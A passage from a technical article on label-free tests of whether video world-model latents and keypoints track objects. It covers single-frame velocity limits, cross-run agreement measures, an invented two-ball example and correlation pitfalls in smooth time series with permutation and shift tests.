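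Straightness can still be useful for planning. *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty on curved paths and found that gradient-based planning became more stable and succeeded more often. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) applied such a penalty to LeWorldModel and also improved its planning. But once a model has trained on this penalty, straight paths are even weaker evidence that it tracks objects.

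### Why one frame can't give a velocity

Looking for the ball's velocity in the latents and checking that it matches the change in position can't work for models such as LeWorldModel. *Frozen in a Frame* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the latents of a single frame contain no information about velocity beyond what can be inferred from the positions.

Without motion blur, a frame depends only on the objects' positions and angles, q, so frame = g(q). The encoder receives only that frame, so its latents, E(g(q)), depend only on q. Two balls at the same place with opposite velocities therefore produce identical frames and identical latents, however large the encoder or long the training. Velocity can be recovered from the latents only if position predicts it in the video, as when balls always roll down the same ramp.

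Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested the released LeWorldModel networks in four environments. Linear probes predicted positions with an R² of about 0.94 to 0.98, but probes for velocity did no better than always predicting the average velocity.

Probes that received the latents of two or three successive frames also failed. The proof doesn't explain this, since two exact positions give the average velocity between them. Small position errors may be responsible, because a latent can do well on position and still fail a test on small displacements. If positions have a standard deviation of 40 pixels and are predicted with an R² of 0.95, the typical error is about 9 pixels. If successive errors were independent, the difference between two predicted positions would be off by almost 13 pixels, more than many objects move in one step.

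A predictor that receives only one frame's latents therefore can't determine which way a ball is moving. If the ball is at pixel 60 and is equally likely to move 5 pixels left or right, predicting that it stays at 60 gives the lowest expected squared error. Zhang, Liu and colleagues confirmed this by starting simulated objects from the same place with opposite velocities. Predictors given one frame produced exactly the same future for both. Predictors given three frames separated the two futures by 89% and 112% of the true distance in two environments, but by only 21% in the third.

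So a law-of-motion test has to calculate velocity from the latents of several frames. It isn't evidence against tracking if velocity can't be found in a single frame's latent, or if a predictor given only one frame can't continue a movement. The proof doesn't apply to encoders that receive several frames at once, such as V-JEPA 2.

A researcher can use ordinary footage to run a similar test on a video-only predictor with a three-frame history. If a ball is at 40, 44, 48, 52 and 56 in five frames, frames 1, 2, 3 and frames 5, 4, 3 end with the same picture but show opposite motion. The predicted position should be 52 for the first sequence and 44 for the second. The test works for motion that looks equally natural in reverse, which excludes motion with strong friction.

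As their own remedy, Zhang, Liu and colleagues add a second set of latents, calculated from the changes between frames and designed to be zero when the frames are identical. In three simulated environments, a linear readout of these latents had correlations of 0.57, 0.88 and 0.30 with the true velocity. On images of the Reacher arm, however, the readout did no better than chance.

### Comparing training runs

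The third kind of comparison uses only the model itself, trained several times from different random weights. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) proposed Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR) in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*. In a disentangled model, each latent follows a single property, such as horizontal position or size. Duan and colleagues assume that disentangled models resemble one another, while entangled ones each mix the properties differently.

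They designed UDR for variational autoencoders, which add noise to their latents and push them towards a Gaussian distribution. It has four steps:

1. Train many models, with several random starts for each choice of settings.
2. Pair each model with others that have the same settings but different starts.
3. For each pair, run both models on the same images and measure how strongly every latent in one is related to every latent in the other, ignoring the sign. Then calculate a similarity score.
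4. Give each model the median of its scores.

The score in the third step is higher when latents in the two models match one-to-one. For each active latent, it takes the strongest relation r to any latent in the other model and divides r² by the sum of the latent's relations to all latents in that model. It then averages the results over the active latents of both models. Suppose run A's latents, x and y, are independent and Gaussian, and the relations are rank correlations.

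| Run B's latents | Relations to x and y | Score |
|---|---|---|
| y and −x | 0 and 1; 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 2x + 5 and y³ | 1 and 0; 0 and 1 | 1 |
| (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 | 0.69 in all four cases | 0.35 |

UDR can therefore detect runs that mix the coordinates differently, which displacement in one direction alone might miss. But it ignores offset, scale and any warp that preserves order. (Duan and colleagues preferred a version based on regression, which gave similar rankings.)

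Duan and colleagues evaluated UDR on 5,400 models, which covered six model types, each trained with six settings and 50 starts on three sets of images. Two of the sets had complete labels, so they could compare UDR's rankings with those of four measures that use labels. The average rank correlation was 0.54, or 0.60 when they also compared models with different settings. This was fairly close to the label-based measures' average correlation with one another, which was 0.67. With only five comparisons per model, UDR's correlation with one of these measures was 0.51, compared with 0.61 for 45 comparisons.

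This evidence comes from still images and one family of models. The theory behind it relies on a side effect of training variational autoencoders, which tends to align latents with separate properties. Klindt and colleagues' theorem doesn't determine the rotation of a JEPA's latents, so two perfect runs could have a low UDR score. For JEPAs, it makes more sense to fit a rotation from one run's latents to the other's and measure the remaining difference.

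### Mistakes that every run shares

Agreement between runs doesn't show that they have learned everything in the scene. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that UDR doesn't penalise models for leaving properties out. When Estermann, Marks and Yanik (2020) used UDR to guide training in *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time*, the best models consistently learned only the properties that changed the image most. One had a UDR score of 0.899 but scored only 0.198 on a label-based measure, where 1 is perfect. Every run could therefore ignore a four-pixel ball and still get a high UDR score.

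Estermann and colleagues solved this by training the models until they agreed, selecting images in which the learned properties hardly varied, and training new models on those images. The new models then had to learn other properties.

*Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (Holtz, Mishne and Cloninger, 2022) compares how the decoder's activations develop during training, instead of comparing only the final latents. On images of simple shapes, its score had a correlation of 0.54 with one label-based measure when using five runs, and 0.61 when using 25. The corresponding correlations for Duan and colleagues' method were 0.51 and 0.59. Because these differences are small and the two experiments used different models, the method of Holtz and colleagues was not clearly better.

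Neither method can detect an error that the training loss encourages in every run. For example, every run could learn the same cosine of a bouncing ball's position, apart from its sign, and the rank correlation between runs would be 1. Twenty keypoint networks could also all follow a ball's shadow instead of the ball.

### Offsets that differ between runs

Disagreement between runs is more informative, especially for keypoints, whose coordinates are already in pixels. Suppose five runs of the same network track a ball that moves 8 pixels to the right.

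| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First frame, ball at 60 | 63 | 55 | 61 | 66 | 58 |
| Second frame, ball at 68 | 71 | 63 | 69 | 74 | 66 |
| Change | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Every run passes the displacement test perfectly. But runs 2 and 4 are 11 pixels apart in both frames, so at least one of them must be 5.5 pixels or more from the ball's centre. This conclusion requires no labels, and it also holds for any other point chosen as the ball's position.

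Comparing runs first requires matching their keypoints. Matching them by the shapes of their paths rather than by their locations avoids rejecting a pair that differs only by an offset. If the distance between two matched keypoints is constant and nonzero, their offsets differ. If it grows as the ball moves right, their scales differ. If it jumps, one of them has probably switched objects.

The spread reveals an ambiguity but doesn't show which run is right. The average of the five runs in the first frame is 60.6, close to the true 60, but only because these offsets happen to fall on both sides of the centre. If the networks tended to track a highlight on the ball's upper left, the average would be biased in that direction. A small spread could also mean that every run has nearly the same offset.

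Longa and Henriques' experiments with 20 random starts per setting suggest that such differences occur, since some networks had the largest offset the theorem allowed and others did not. Training even two or three more networks takes little compute, and comparing them is therefore a practical way to look for an offset that neither measured motion nor laws of motion can reveal.

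## Combining the tests on an unlabelled video

No label-free test catches every error, and some take much more work than others. A researcher can start with those that take the least work, because a bad result may make the rest unnecessary.

In this invented example, a fixed camera films a red ball and an orange ball rolling on a table. The footage consists of 24 clips of 200 frames, each 128 by 128 pixels. A convolutional network trained on this footage has a keypoint for each ball, A for red and B for orange. A predictor moves the keypoints forward in time, and a decoder draws the next frame.

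### The tests in order of cost

| Test | Control | Result that ends the inquiry | Illustrative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Draw the keypoints on 48 random frames | Keypoints from an untrained network | A keypoint stays still while its ball moves | Both are on or near a ball in every frame, but on the wrong balls in 3 |
| 2. Shift whole frames by random amounts | The untrained network | The keypoint doesn't follow the shift | Slope of 1.00 for both, and for the untrained network |
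| 3. Compare each keypoint's movement with a tracker's | The tracker's path from another clip | Agreement is no better than with the wrong clip | Slope of 0.98 in 21 clips, but the keypoints change balls in 3 |
| 4. Add 8 to A's horizontal coordinate before the predictor runs | The same edit to B | The predicted red ball doesn't move | The red ball moves 7.8 pixels and the orange ball 0.1 |
| 5. Cut out one ball and paste it 8 pixels to the right | Pasting it back in the same place | The keypoint doesn't respond | A rises by 6 and B by 8 |
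| 6. Paste a panel over a ball's path | A panel that hides nothing | The prediction is no better than assuming the ball stopped | 27 pixels off after 15 frames, against 30 for a stopped ball |
| 7. Train three more networks | Matching keypoints by the shape of their paths | None | The A keypoints are up to 5 pixels apart, the B keypoints less than 1 |

Passing the second test is weak evidence of tracking here, because the untrained network passes it too. It does rule out a wrong scale. If the slope were 0.5, the researcher could correct for it and continue.

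In the three clips with a swap, keypoint A follows the red ball until the balls cross and then follows the orange one. The tracker could have made the mistake instead, so the researcher needs to watch those clips. The balls' different colours make this easy to check.

The fifth test shows that keypoint A partly follows the ball's shadow, which the earlier tests missed. A rose by 8 when the whole frame shifted 8 pixels, but by only 6 when the red ball moved without its shadow. Moving the shadow alone raises A by the other 2, so A is a weighted average of the two positions, with a weight of three quarters on the ball and one quarter on the shadow. If the shadow is 12 pixels to the right of the ball, A is 3 pixels too far right. The tracker comparison couldn't reveal this error because the shadow moves with the ball.

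The sixth test uses A's position in the original clip as the reference, because that clip shows where the ball really went. Failing this test refutes only the claim that the model follows hidden balls. Similarly, failing the fourth test refutes only the claim that the model uses the keypoint, and only if other latents aren't compensating.

The next table shows which errors each test can expose. "Sometimes" means that whether the test exposes it depends on the size of the error or on which frames or training runs the researcher compares.

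| Error | Draw keypoints | Shift frame | Compare with tracker | Edit latent | Move one ball | Hide ball | Retrain | Label frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | Sometimes | No | No | Sometimes | No | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Wrong scale | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Swapped objects | Sometimes | No | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
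| Tracking the shadow | Sometimes | No | No | No | Yes | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Tracking the background | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Losing a hidden object | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Position present but unused | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Comparing the latents with a tracker's output can miss a swap between two balls if the tracker makes the same swap. The test that moves one ball can detect that a latent follows the ball's shadow instead of the ball only if the shadow stays where it was.

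### Why unrelated series can correlate

The tracker comparison involves two smooth series, which can correlate strongly even when they are unrelated. If a ball rolls steadily to the right while the daylight steadily fades, position and brightness have a correlation of −1. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical demonstration from 2021, in which the neuroscientist Guido Meijer reported that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices.

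This happens because neighbouring frames contain nearly the same information. Suppose each value of the keypoint has a correlation of a with its value in the next frame, and the ball's position has a corresponding correlation of b. If each series depends on its past only through the previous value, n frames are worth about

n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

independent ones. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, applies this formula to conversations with chatbots. With a = b = 0.95, the number of frames shrinks by a factor of 19.5, as *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) also calculates, so a 200-frame clip is worth only about 10 independent frames.

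Unrelated series of this kind typically have a correlation of about 1/√10 ≈ 0.3 in either direction, whereas 200 independent frames would give about 0.07. In a standard test that assumes independent frames, any correlation beyond about 0.14 in either direction is significant at the 5% level, so roughly two thirds of these unrelated pairs would count as significant.

Longer clips help if the series keep returning to an average, but not if they wander freely. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, simulated 2,000 pairs of unrelated random walks, each 5,000 steps long. Distance correlation, a measure from 0 to 1 that also detects nonlinear relationships, averaged 0.50 and exceeded 0.3 in 82% of the pairs. A ball can't wander beyond the frame, but over a short clip its path can look much like a random walk.

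Shuffling the frames of one series doesn't give a valid comparison, because it destroys that series' smoothness. The shuffled correlations are then all small, so the real one looks exceptional even if the two series are unrelated. Zhu and Xie prove that a shuffling test becomes almost certain to give a false positive on unrelated random walks as the walks get longer.

Testing on held-out frames doesn't solve the problem either. In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, Harris (2020) simulated neurons whose activity drifted slowly, along with an unrelated behaviour. When he held out random time points, the neurons appeared to predict the behaviour in every simulation. When he held out continuous blocks, they still appeared to in 54% or 92% of simulations, depending on the type of behaviour.

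### Whole clips and wrong pairings

With several clips, a researcher can treat each clip as a single observation. Harris's session permutation test compares the average correlation between the keypoint's path and the tracker's path in the same clip with the average after re-pairing paths across clips, for example matching the keypoint's path in clip 1 with the tracker's path in clip 7. If the real pairing gives a higher average correlation than nearly all the others, chance is unlikely to explain it. The smallest possible p-value is one divided by the number of ways to pair the clips. Harris recommends at least five clips, which allow 120 pairings.

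In the two-ball example, suppose keypoint A's average correlation with the tracker's red ball is 0.93 for the real pairing and 0.35 for wrong pairings. The 0.35 shows how much of the agreement comes from patterns that all the clips share. For example, someone may always roll the red ball in from the left, which makes its paths similar across clips. If none of 10,000 random re-pairings reaches 0.93, the p-value is about 0.0001.

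Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, also prefer wrong pairings of real recordings to artificially scrambled ones. In their study of how brain activity follows speech, one of the highest correlations came from a speech signal filtered to a very narrow range of slow frequencies, although this signal contained almost no information about the speech. A slow ball could likewise get a higher correlation than a fast one without the model tracking it any better, so each ball needs its own set of wrong pairings.

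A keypoint on the shadow would also pass a test against chance, so the size of the error matters more. The researcher should also estimate its uncertainty from whole clips, by drawing 24 clips at random with replacement, recalculating the slope or error, and repeating this a few thousand times. The spread of the results gives the uncertainty. When Schessl resampled whole recordings of counselling sessions instead of single utterances, the confidence intervals widened by a median factor of 1.7.

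Harris's *A test for partial correlation between repeatedly observed nonstationary nonlinear timeseries* (2021) uses repeated recordings to check whether one series predicts another after accounting for a third. The test could check whether a keypoint follows the red ball after accounting for the orange ball's path. It can't tell whether a keypoint follows a ball or a shadow that always stays the same distance from the ball.

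### Shifting one series in time

If the researcher has only one long clip, they can compare the keypoint's path with the tracker's path at other times. A circular shift does this by shifting one series in time and moving the frames pushed past the end to the beginning. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* applies a separate random shift to each recording session and pools the results.

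Circular shifts preserve most of a series' smoothness but create a jump where its end meets its beginning. In Harris's simulations, this jump made the shifted series worse predictors, so unrelated series often appeared to be related. Geirnaert and colleagues point out that small shifts also leave the series partly aligned, and that short recordings allow too few large shifts.

Cutting off the ends avoids the jump. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, and Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, independently developed the same test. For a 200-frame clip, it works as follows:

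1. Remove 19 frames from each end of the keypoint's series, leaving 162.
2. Correlate these with the tracker's positions in the same 162 frames, and again with the tracker's series shifted by each whole number of frames from −19 to 19.
3. Count the shifts, including zero, that give a correlation at least as high as zero shift does.
4. Divide the count by 20. The relationship is significant at the 5% level only if the result is 0.05, which means that zero shift gave the highest correlation of all.

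The test is valid if the tracker's series is stationary, meaning that its statistical properties don't change over time. Then, if the two series are unrelated, every shift is equally likely to beat all the shifts within 19 frames of it. At most one of any 20 neighbouring shifts can do this, so the probability is at most 1/20. A ball that bounces around for the whole clip may produce a stationary series, but a ball that rolls across the table once does not.

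This test can miss a real relationship if the keypoint lags behind the ball by a frame or two, because the correlation then peaks at a different shift. Yuan and Shou suggest testing several possible lags with a stricter threshold for each. Testing three lags requires removing at least 3/0.05 − 1 = 59 frames from each end. The researcher has to choose the lags before looking at the data.

Tests that edit the video avoid most of these difficulties if the researcher chooses the displacements at random. To see what chance would produce, the researcher can generate thousands of new lists of displacements by the same random rule and recalculate the slope with each. Harris found this the most reliable of the methods he compared, and *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* uses it for stimuli that the experimenters placed at random.

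### What a few dozen labelled frames add

If a person can see the balls, labelling a few frames is much faster than training three more networks. At ten seconds per ball, labelling 36 frames takes 12 minutes.

Labels are mainly useful for revealing a constant offset. If the labeller's clicks and the keypoint's random errors together give a typical error of 2 pixels, averaging over 24 frames from different clips reduces this to 2/√24 ≈ 0.4 pixels, so keypoint A's 3-pixel offset would be obvious. Twenty-four neighbouring frames would be much less useful, because they share lighting, ball position and probably errors.

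The labelled positions should also be spread across the frame. The slope has a typical error of about 0.014 if their standard deviation is 30 pixels, but about 0.08 if all the labelled balls are near the centre, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The labeller shouldn't see the keypoints, since they could influence where the labeller clicks.

Random frames can miss occasional failures. If the keypoints swap halfway through 3 of the 24 clips, labelling one random frame from each clip has a one in eight chance of missing all three swaps. So the other 12 frames could come from moments when a failure seems likely, such as after a crossing or when the keypoint disagrees with the tracker.

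Some evidence supports choosing which frames to label this way. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) use the agreement and disagreement between candidate models to decide which examples to label. Their method found a model within 1% of the best accuracy with fewer than 25 labels in over half of their tests, and with fewer than 100 in over 80%. The tests were classification tasks, so these numbers may not apply to positions. The researcher should calculate the average error from the random frames only, because frames chosen for likely failures would exaggerate it.

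Labels can also help to choose between training runs. Kay and colleagues note that label-free methods for choosing models have proved unreliable, and *AgentSSL* (2026) still describes choosing without a large labelled set as an open challenge. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019), Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues trained 23,040 models on still images and tried to pick the best from groups of 36. With two of their three measures, 100 labelled images were enough to identify good models. Rounding every label to one of five values did little harm, as did replacing 10% of the labels with random ones.

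Locatello and colleagues therefore recommend labelling more properties roughly rather than fewer properties precisely. Rough labels are enough to show which latent follows which ball, but not to measure an offset. Dividing a 128-pixel frame into five equal parts makes each about 26 pixels wide, which is too coarse to reveal a 3-pixel error.

Studies of face landmarks suggest that extra labels soon stop helping much. When Rahaman and colleagues fitted a regression from their network's landmarks to annotated ones, the error was 11.1% of the distance between the eyes with one labelled image and 4.6% with all 19,000. Zhang and colleagues needed fewer than 200 labelled images to get below 4%, and in *Unsupervised Learning of Landmarks based on Inter-Intra Subject Consistencies* (2020) the results levelled off at about 100 labelled images. Correcting one coordinate of a keypoint requires only a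 slope and a constant, so a few dozen labelled frames should be enough if the error is the same everywhere.

The researcher could also add the labels to the training data. In 70.5% of Locatello and colleagues' comparisons with 100 labels, this worked better than using the labels only to choose a model. But some labelled clips should stay out of training to serve as an independent check.
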